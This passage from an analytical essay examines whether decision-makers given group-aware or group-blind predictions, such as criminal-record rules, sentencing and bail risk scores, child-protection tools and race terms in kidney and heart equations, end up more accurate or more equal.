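That preference may have been profitable, because among workers with the same score on the easy quiz, men got about half a question more right on the hard quiz, on average. With so few workers, this difference could be chance. Employers gave much more weight to individual scores than to group. When the woman or even-month worker had the better score on the easy quiz, employers chose that worker nearly 90 percent of the time.

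The charts resemble aware advice because they report outcomes separately for each group. But employers studied 12 sets of charts and made a paid choice after each, which gave them far more practice than a loan officer gets from a single score. The experiment also compared group figures with no figures, so it doesn't show how employers would have responded to a blind average.

### Hiding criminal records

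"Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications, though employers can still check records later. Supporters hoped the policies would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. But employers who can't see applicants' records may use race to guess who has one.

Agan and Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016) by sending nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted the policy. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and randomly varied whether an applicant had a felony conviction.

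The researchers couldn't randomise which employers had the question about convictions on their forms, so this is not a pure experiment. They measured how the racial gap in callbacks changed at employers that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change over the same period at the many employers that had never asked it, whose applications the policy didn't affect.

Before the policy, white applicants to the affected employers received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they received 45 percent more. Agan and Starr find some support for the idea that the gap grew both because Black applicants without a record received fewer callbacks and because white applicants with a record received more. The published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), reports that the gap grew from 7 to 43 percent and argues that employers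 probably overestimate racial differences in conviction rates.

A rough calculation with the 2016 figures makes it plausible that employers exaggerate the racial difference in conviction rates. Among employers that asked about convictions, 8.4 percent of applications with a conviction got a callback, and the rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for those without one. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25 percent of Black people in the US have a felony conviction, compared with 6 percent of everyone else. If employers knew these rates and called applicants back in proportion to their chance of having no conviction, hiding the records would widen the racial gap in callbacks by 0.19 × 5.2, or about 1 percentage point. The gap grew by about 4 points.

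The true difference in conviction rates may be larger among young men applying for entry-level jobs. But on these assumptions, it would have to be about 77 percentage points to explain the whole increase, which is hardly credible. Employers could also have responded more sharply than the calculation assumes if they interviewed only their top few candidates.

The policy hid a fact about each applicant but left race visible, whereas a blind prediction leaves out the group itself. In both cases, decision-makers have to rely on their beliefs about the missing information. A designer who removes a feature from an algorithm because it is correlated with race could therefore cause the same problem if the decision-maker can still see race. No employer received accurate group averages, so the study doesn't show whether they would have corrected employers' beliefs.

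A callback also may not lead to a job, and studies of employment have disagreed. The Washington Examiner reported that Shoag and Veuger found that the policies helped low-skilled Black workers and probably hurt women, who are less likely to have convictions. The economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job under the policies.

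### Warnings about an algorithm's bias

Another approach is to tell people how biased the algorithm is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people in the US, split equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates modelled on the COMPAS records. The researchers copied each criminal history across all four groups, so reoffending was equally common in each.

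Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a fictitious system's recommendation to grant or deny parole, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The charts, produced by a random number generator, supposedly showed how biased the system was and which group the bias hurt. The recommendations were right half the time in every group.

The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups, ignoring which group had the higher accuracy. The average difference fell sharply when participants had advice, and again when they had the chart. Daish and colleagues concluded that the explanations made people fairer.

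The number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and charts. In the first condition, each participant judged only four Black and four white candidates. Someone with a 60 percent chance of being right about every candidate would still usually get more right in one group than in the other. Longer series of decisions reduce these accidental differences, as the last row shows:

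| Average difference in accuracy | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Between women and men | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Expected by chance at 60% accuracy | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The reported differences are no larger than chance would produce, so the whole decline could be an artefact of the design. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of questions would have no significant effect, but this calculation suggests otherwise. A better test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

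Other results give little evidence that the charts changed how people used the advice. Participants agreed with the recommendations 59 percent of the time without the charts and 57 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. Overall accuracy was about 60 percent throughout. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 percent when participants decided alone to 63 percent with the charts, but each participant made only eight decisions, so these percentages may rest on very few denials per person.

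Daish and colleagues also found that participants rated the system with charts as harder to use. When asked which group, if any, the displayed bias hurt, participants answered correctly 60 percent of the time. A real explanation might help more, since it could give people accurate information about the algorithm's errors.

### When people do not follow Bayes' rule

The theory assumes that people combine advice with their own beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) tested this assumption with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether the radiologists saw extra information about the patient. The extra information improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently improve them.

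Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it partly reflected what they had already seen. The experiment concerned disease, not differences between groups, but both mistakes could affect how people use group-aware advice.

Giving advice too little weight makes the reversal smaller but does not necessarily eliminate it. By Bayes' rule, the hiring manager who expects a 10-point gap when the true one is 4 should give the aware average about 93 percent of the weight. If he gives it only half that weight, aware advice is still better than blind advice on both measures, with a disparity of 7.2 rather than 10 and a risk of 103.0 rather than 109.2.

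More data would not solve this problem, because a manager who always gives the advice half the proper weight would still end up with a disparity of 7 instead of 4. The theorems would then be right about which kind of advice produces the smaller disparity, but wrong about how small it can become. Underweighting the advice might explain why participants in the maths experiment moved only part of the way to the aware averages. They might equally have had strong prior beliefs, which would justify moving slowly.

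The reversal can fail if the manager discounts advice about only one group. Suppose he expects 60 points from women and 50 from men, when the true averages are 62 and 58. If he accepts favorable advice about women but ignores it about men, his estimates become about 61.9 and 50. The disparity rises from 10 to 11.9, even though every piece of advice was accurate on average. With blind advice, it would have stayed at 10.

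Failing to allow for overlap between advice and what a manager already knows can make a mistaken belief harder to correct. Suppose the manager's view comes entirely from watching the same 100 trainees whose scores go into the averages. The averages repeat what he already knows, but he treats them as another 100 cases. His estimates don't change, but he would now need 200 new cases instead of 100 to move them halfway to a different answer. If the examiners had marked men too low, he would take the same error in the averages as confirmation. He could also count the group twice, as he did when he mistook aware advice for blind.

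Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, each case should usually go to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. An employer who divided cases this way in the hiring example would face the original trade-off again in the cases given to the algorithm.

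## Field studies of professionals given risk scores

When courts and agencies gave risk scores to professionals, differences between groups grew in some places, shrank in others and often did not change measurably. The best evidence that scores made decisions more accurate comes from a randomised trial in child protection. The studies mostly compare decisions made with and without advice, and none compares a group-blind score with a group-aware one.

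### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders adds up points for the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status, but not race. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having served five or more terms in jail or prison adds only 9. If the total falls below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends diversion, which means probation or a shorter jail term. The sheet doesn't give the probability that the person will reoffend.

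Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated after sentencing than those just above, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The advice therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44 percent of cases.

The researchers then compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the tool arrived in 2002. Average incarceration and sentence length for eligible defendants did not change, because judges became harsher with people who did not get the recommendation. The published version of the study found no detectable gain in public safety, although reoffending should have fallen if the tool had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people.

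One reason is that the score predicts poorly. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 50 percent for random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, report 57.9 percent for Virginia's tool. Their more flexible model, which used many more inputs, including race, reached only 59.1 percent.

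Judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under state guidelines. Young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the tool.

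### Leniency that differs at the same score

In Virginia, both the risk scores and judges' use of them contributed to a racial gap. Among defendants for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial difference in scores.

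Among defendants whom the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were also about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference among defendants the tool did recommend, but the study led by Yi-Jen Ho found one.

A rough calculation shows how the two sources combine. The published figures imply that the tool recommended diversion for about 53 percent of white defendants and 42 percent of Black defendants. Suppose judges follow 44 percent of these recommendations in both groups and divert 16 percent of everyone else. They would then divert 30.8 percent of white defendants and 27.8 percent of Black defendants, a gap of 3 points that comes entirely from the score. If they instead divert 18 percent of the remaining white defendants and 15 percent of the remaining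 Black defendants, the totals become 31.8 and 27.2 percent, and the gap widens to 4.6 points because judges are more lenient toward white defendants at the same score.

Sentence lengths show a similar pattern. In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same score, recommended sentence and judge, controlling for sex, age, employment and marital status. Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer. The estimate hardly changed when they also controlled for a prediction of reoffending that used race, so accurate beliefs about racial differences in reconviction can't explain much of the gap. Exaggerated beliefs, prejudice or case details missing from the data could explain more of it. Prosecutors may also have contributed, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas.

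These findings don't show that the tool made the gap worse. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac's statewide estimates showed no clear change in the gap, but they can't rule out a 12 percent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Their 2019 analysis of the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff found that Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' sentences. This result deserves less weight than the statewide one, and the abstract of their 2024 published version does not mention it.

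### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must pay bail to get out of jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the 12 questions behind the risk score that the state started using in March 2011. The questions cover the charge, past convictions, missed court dates, drug or alcohol abuse, housing and income, but not race or sex. Judges saw only whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high.

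Just before the reform of June 2011, 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate risk score, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The reform introduced a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright compared the two risk groups before and after the reform and found lenient decisions rose by 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases.

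The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently done before in only about 80 percent of cases. Some of the increase could therefore come from judges looking at the level for the first time. To check this, Albright looked at people who faced minor charges and had no missed court dates, convictions or other risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from a "low" rating for these people, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

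Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because whoever wrote it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. There is similar evidence from Virginia, where sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after the state introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, even though the tool could only recommend longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score would help them defend a lenient decision.

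According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, an earlier paper by Albright on the same reform found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Their discretion increased the racial gap in detention before trial.

Stevenson and Doleac note that the growth in racial gaps found by early bail studies came largely from judges adopting the tools more in some regions than in others. In a hypothetical example, two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants. One has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the other has the reverse. Judges in both release 30 percent. A reform then leads judges in the mostly white county to release 60 percent, while judges in the other county ignore it. Across both counties, judges now release 54 percent of white defendants and 36 percent of Black defendants, which creates an 18-point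 gap even though no judge treats the two groups differently.

Judging whether overrides are mistakes is harder than counting them, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can partly solve this problem by using lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

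Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides of algorithmic recommendations in bail decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) cites their work both as an example of questionable overrides and as a study in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's biases. We therefore cannot tell from a high override rate alone whether discretion is doing harm.

### A randomised trial in child protection

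Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and chose about 30 percent. The trial covered families with 4,681 children in total, and the researchers randomly selected which families' risk scores the teams could see.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. It used several hundred features, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, and excluded race, ethnicity and disability. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. The teams didn't have to consult the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73 percent of cases.

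To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state:

- Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). The average in the comparison group was 0.17 admissions per child.
- An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).
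- The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent. The researchers had not planned this test in advance.

The estimates for the main outcomes are borderline statistically significant, but other evidence supports them. A temporary fault kept the team from seeing the scores of 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, and these children did no better than the comparison group. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6 percent when it had not.

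With the tool, the teams did not investigate more children overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it.

The teams' discussion notes suggest how this happened. With the tool, workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior" or "new" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the changes in discussion were small. A model that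 predicted whether a team had the tool from the topics in its notes did only slightly better than chance.

### How firm are the results on race?

Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, both groups were investigated at similar rates. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm to the low-scoring Black children, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

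Only 170 of the children in the trial, about 4 percent, were Black. Once the researchers divided them by score and by access to the tool, the smallest group had only 23 children. The average report named more than two children, so those 23 may have come from only about ten families. The estimated fall of 13 percentage points in investigations of Black children at all scores is imprecise. The result for low-scoring children is encouraging, but I would not expect an effect as large as 60 points in a bigger trial.

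The estimates suggest that the tool cut the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant joint result in earlier versions of the study, but withdrew it after tracing it to an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

They also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had selected the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation. This rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own. The gaps in investigation rates were smaller when workers used the tool than under the rule, though some estimates are imprecise. On child health, workers with the tool did about as well as the rule would have under assumptions that favoured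 the rule. The evidence that advising workers is better than automating their decisions is therefore stronger for equal investigation rates than for preventing harm.

### Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar tool from the same developers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of the workers who screen calls there. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9 percent when workers made the decisions, compared with the 20 percent it would have been under the algorithm alone.

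This comparison differs from the one in the Colorado trial. It shows that the workers' decisions were more equal than the algorithm's would have been, but not whether the tool made the workers' own decisions more or less equal. A smaller gap in investigation rates also doesn't necessarily mean that decisions were more accurate, since the rates don't show which children were in danger.

Other research suggests that such workers can override the algorithm in the right cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare call screeners were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

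### University admissions

The admissions experiment tested whether it matters which score an expert sees. It covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers trained two models on the university's past decisions, using grades, essays, activities and personal details, including race, ethnicity and gender. They left out SAT and ACT scores. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73 percent of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

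When the models gave an applicant different scores, the university admitted 4.4 percent of applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0 percent of those whose lower score was shown. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and there was no significant effect within any of the groups tested, including women, men and underrepresented minorities.

The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But with an admission rate of 4 percent, an increase of one point would raise admissions by a quarter, so the effect could still matter to applicants. The result could mean that officers gave the score little weight, or that they used it but ignored small differences. Since every application came with a score, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

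### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the comparisons themselves:

| Setting | What the study compares | Result for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | Before and after the tool | No clear statewide change in the racial gap |
| Kentucky bail | Before and after lenient recommendations | More harsh overrides for Black defendants |
| Colorado child protection | Score shown or hidden at random | Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children; other estimates imprecise |
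| Allegheny child protection | Workers with the tool against the algorithm alone | Racial gap of 9 percent instead of 20 percent |
| University admissions | One of two scores shown at random | No detectable effect in any group |

The settings also differ in what the staff know. Colorado's teams heard the new allegation, which the algorithm lacked, while the algorithm summarised a long history that the teams had little time to read. A Virginia judge already had the defendant's age and criminal record, and the score added little to them. In an education trial at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm didn't have.

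Professionals may also care about more than the predicted outcome. Virginia's judges wanted to spare young people, and admissions officers have to put together a whole class. Colorado's workers may have looked for children a visit would help, rather than those most likely to enter foster care. Overrides for such reasons can look like errors if we judge them only by the predicted outcome.

Group discussion may have helped in Colorado, where teams had to agree on each decision. Larger teams showed greater gains in equity on some measures. But Grimon and Mills did not assign team size at random, so busier days or different staff could explain the pattern.

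Overrides can reduce some disparities and add to others. Virginia's judges used their discretion to protect young defendants from a score that counted heavily against them, but were also more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. In Allegheny, workers' overrides narrowed the racial gap. Limiting overrides could therefore widen the racial gap in Allegheny, while in Virginia it could help Black defendants but harm young ones.

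### What the studies imply about group information

These studies vary whether professionals get advice, what form it takes or which score they see. Because none of them varies whether the advice includes group information, an agency can use them to learn whether a particular tool helped its staff, but not whether adding or removing race or sex would have improved the tool.

The field studies allow a limited check on the theory. In the hiring model, blind advice leaves the manager's disparity unchanged. Virginia's score was blind to race, and the statewide racial gap did not clearly change, which is consistent with the model. But the gap would also have stayed the same if judges had mostly ignored the score.

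The fall in investigations of low-scoring Black children in Colorado is harder to explain with the model, because that score was blind to race too. Workers may have wrongly assumed that the score already accounted for race. When the manager made the same mistake about sex, his disparity almost vanished. Workers may also have misjudged Black families' histories, which the score summarised for them. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score replaced a stereotype as the workers' starting point. With so few children, chance could also explain much of the change.

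Virginia's risk score took sex into account, and every judge saw the same version. Women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than those of men with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Judges may have counted sex twice because they didn't realise that the score already included it. Or they may have wanted to avoid separating mothers from their children, as Stevenson and Doleac suggest. Telling a random half of judges that the score already includes sex would help distinguish these explanations.

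The admissions experiment comes closest to varying group information, because one model scored underrepresented minorities about half a point higher on average than the other did, but both models used race. Earlier research at the same university found that removing race from an algorithm that ranks applicants made the top of the ranking less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. Any effect on who gets in would depend on how much weight admissions officers give the ranking.

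## Race and sex in decision aids: medicine, courts and the law

Over the past few years, American medicine has been removing race from formulas that doctors use every day. This is the largest real-world case of institutions removing group information from advice that professionals already relied on. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and hospitals that have made the change. The doctor usually knows the patient's race whether or not the formula uses it, much as the hiring manager knows which applicants are women, but that knowledge can be imprecise. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician reports that race can be hard to find in a patient's record, and a doctor who can't find it there may go by appearance.

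### The kidney equation

Doctors assess kidney function by how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring this rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The estimate is called the eGFR, and higher creatinine lowers it. According to HCPLive (2026), developers included race in the equations because studies had found higher creatinine in Black patients. They assumed this did not reflect worse kidney function, so they added a term that raised Black patients' estimates. The version widely used from 2009 multiplied them by about 1.16.

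The race term mattered most at an eGFR of 20, where American transplant candidates start to build up waiting time. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine, and the equation without its race term gives 18 for both. The white patient starts building up waiting time, but the Black patient's estimate is 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so he doesn't start until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.2. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, puts the resulting delay in eligibility at nearly two years.

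A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology studied the problem for ten months. It unanimously recommended a new equation, published in 2021, that estimates kidney function without using race, according to the foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates in July 2022.

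The OPTN then tried to correct for past use of the race term through a policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, which took effect in January 2023. Transplant programmes had to search their lists for Black candidates whose eGFR had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The network backdated those candidates' waiting time to the date of the old test. The University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus reported that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received such a change in the first year.

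Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the race-neutral kidney function policy in a study of 181,314 cases from January 2022 to June 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates gained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, a short-term rise according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026).

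This is good evidence that the old race term had harmed Black patients, although nobody could randomise the policy. It reflects the effect of the credits more than that of the new equation, because the credits went to people whom the old equation had already delayed. The credits also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so a candidate who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

A more important limit here is that the study examines a rule applied automatically. The waiting-time clock starts when a patient's eGFR falls to 20, regardless of the doctor's impression of the patient. In the clinic, doctors use the eGFR as advice, so removing race from the equation could have a different effect. A doctor who trained on the old equation might see a race-free estimate of 19 for a Black patient, multiply it by 1.16 in her head, and treat him as if it were 22. In the theory of mistaken beliefs,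 a blind prediction leaves this kind of believed gap between groups in place. Transplant rates under a fixed cutoff can't show how many doctors make this adjustment.

Many doctors may still see results from the old equation. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. The California Health Care Foundation found race-based tools still embedded in the state's record systems, laboratories and vendors' software, with no consistent inventory of them. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four algorithms, and that 721 patients have moved onto or up the transplant list since those systems switched kidney equations. That count has no comparison group, so some of those patients might have joined or moved up the list anyway.

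### The heart-risk calculator

Race worked in the opposite direction in the standard calculator for heart attacks and strokes. Doctors used its estimate of a patient's ten-year risk to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the calculator gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients whose risk factors were otherwise the same, which may have led doctors to prescribe statins to Black patients disproportionately often.

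The replacement equations, called PREVENT, leave out race. Doctors can add a deprivation index for the patient's postcode, which accounts for one of the conditions that race may have been a proxy for. Undark dates the change to March 2026 and reports that using PREVENT was uncommon before then. Because these calculators estimate risk over ten years, it will take a long time to learn whether the switch prevented or caused heart attacks.

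The race term in the kidney equation raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, while the one in the heart equation raised their estimated risk. Removing race therefore tends to give them more kidney treatment and less heart treatment. Someone who supports both removals because they help Black patients has to believe that both adjustments were wrong. These are separate factual questions, and the answer to one is weak evidence about the other.

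An essay in Inverse separates diagnostic algorithms, which estimate something that is already true, from prognostic ones, which predict something that hasn't happened yet. The kidney equation is diagnostic, so researchers can immediately check its estimates against directly measured kidney function. The heart calculator is prognostic. The outcomes it predicts depend partly on the care that patients later receive, so a racial difference in past heart attacks may include the effects of worse treatment.

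### The case for taking race out

Race is a poor proxy for whatever causes the difference. Glenda Roberts, a patient representative to the kidney task force, identifies as Black but learned from a DNA test that her ancestry was 48 percent African. According to AAFP, she would have joined the transplant list sooner if she had been classed as white. The 2024 edition of the international guideline on kidney disease calls race "not a biological variable but a social construct" and tells doctors to keep it out of eGFR equations, according to Pharmacy Times (2026).

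Records of race are also often wrong. KFF notes that they differ from what patients report about themselves, especially for people who identify as Hispanic. Suppose true kidney function differs by 8 mL/min between two equally large groups of people with the same creatinine. An estimate that ignores group is off by 4 mL/min for everyone. If the records misstate the group of one patient in ten, an estimate that uses recorded group is off by only 0.8 for the nine recorded correctly, but by 7.2 for the tenth. The average squared error falls from 16 to 5.8. Errors in the records therefore don't overturn the statistical case for using race, but they concentrate the remaining harm on a few people.

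Critics also object to what people learn from using the formula. In The EDU Ledger, a researcher named Jones argues that when doctors use race, other people take it as a sign that race is real, and the practice then spreads beyond medicine. The hiring experiment with birth months lends this worry some support, because its charts created a new disparity. A race term might likewise create a disparity in the decisions of a doctor who had never expected a difference.

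### The case for keeping it

Removing race made the kidney equation less accurate for patients who are not Black. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, tested it against measured kidney function. At the median, its estimates were 3.6 mL/min too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. We would expect errors in opposite directions from an equation that ignores race, because it fits an average that falls between the groups. The old equation's estimates were 3.7 too high for Black patients and only 0.5 too high for others. The typical error for Black patients therefore stayed about the same size but changed direction. They now reach treatment thresholds too early instead of too late, while other patients now tend to reach them late.

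Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that race deserves no special status as an input. If it changes the probability of illness, doctors should use it, like any other characteristic that does. The reasoning is short. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise fall ill and a cost C to one who wouldn't. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected gain from treatment is

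rB − (1 − r)C = (B + C)(r − t), where t = C/(B + C).

The doctor should treat whenever r is above t. If she knows r for each race, she can make the best choice for each. If she knows only the average, she has to make the same choice for both, which can never be better on average than choosing separately. Manski and colleagues reach the same conclusions when they add a second period in which society can act on the causes of disease, such as bad housing.

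Soroush Saghafian studied breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease with Madison Coots and others. He told the Harvard Kennedy School that including race improves predictions but that the benefit "is not as large as people think".

The formula shows why this can happen. Suppose the treatment threshold t is 7.5 percent and 1,000 patients have a race-blind risk of 8 percent, so the doctor treats them all. When race is included, 500 have a risk of 9 percent and 500 a risk of 7 percent, so she stops treating the second group. Of that group, 35 would fall ill without treatment and so lose its benefit, while 465 avoid treatment they didn't need. These effects nearly cancel, so changing 500 people's care does about as much good as treating three more people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Patients far from the threshold gain nothing, because their treatment doesn't change. A hospital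 might reasonably give up a benefit of this size to keep its patients' trust, though a larger difference in risk would make the decision harder.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson add an argument about data quality. They found that a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black people than for white people. Suppose that a fifth of people in both groups have a family history, which raises their risk from 4 to 10 percent, but that Black patients' files miss half of these histories. A blank entry then means a risk of 4 percent for a white patient and 4.7 percent for a Black patient. A formula that ignores race gives both about 4.4 percent, so too few Black patients get screened. Including race corrects for the missing records without assuming anything about biology, so the objection that race isn't biological doesn't apply.

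Both sides would accept a better measurement in place of race. Manski and his co-author John Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that medicine needs race only until it can measure what race is linked to, such as exposure to pollution. For kidneys, a substitute already exists. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate, with smaller differences between groups. Where such a test is affordable, there is much less reason to argue over the race term.

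### What each side assumes about the doctor

Manski and colleagues assume a doctor who wants only what is best for the patient and acts correctly on the probabilities she is given. But a doctor who also knew how risk differs by race could adjust an estimate that left race out, so removing race from the formula wouldn't harm her patients. The argument for keeping race therefore holds only if the doctor reasons well but doesn't already know the size of the difference. This fairly describes many busy doctors, who can hardly be expected to remember how inaccurate each of dozens of formulas is for each group.

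Critics of race terms in medical formulas are concerned about two kinds of doctor. The first trusts formulas too much and treats the race term as proof of a biological difference. If she simply follows the formula's number, removing race does give patients with the same file the same care, as it would if the decision were automated. The second is biased. KFF cites studies in which health care providers saw Black patients as less cooperative with treatment and associated Hispanic patients with risky behaviour. Removing race from the formula does not change such beliefs or prevent her from acting on them, since she can see the patient. A number that takes race into account might correct an exaggerated belief, but it would not correct a prejudice.

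A trial could settle much of this by randomly giving doctors race-free or race-aware estimates for the same patients and recording what the doctors prescribe. The transplant data can't replace such a trial because those decisions followed a cutoff.

### Sex in the courtroom

Courts have faced the same question about sex. In 2013 the state of Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three of the program's scales. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and his history, in ruling out probation, and gave him sentences that included six years of confinement. Loomis appealed, partly because the scores took his sex into account.

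In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average. The court reasoned that a tool that doesn't account for this difference will misclassify both sexes, so using sex "promotes accuracy" and serves defendants as well as the courts. It also found no proof that the judge himself had relied on sex.

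The Broward County figures support the concern about accuracy. Suppose a fifth of high-risk defendants are women and a judge sees only the combined reoffending rate of 58.5 percent, not the separate rates of 47.5 percent for women and 61.2 percent for men. The combined rate overstates the women's risk by 11 points and understates the men's by less than 3. A single score for both sexes therefore produces larger errors for the smaller group. Loomis, as a man, would probably have benefited from a score that ignored sex, but it would have overstated women's risk.

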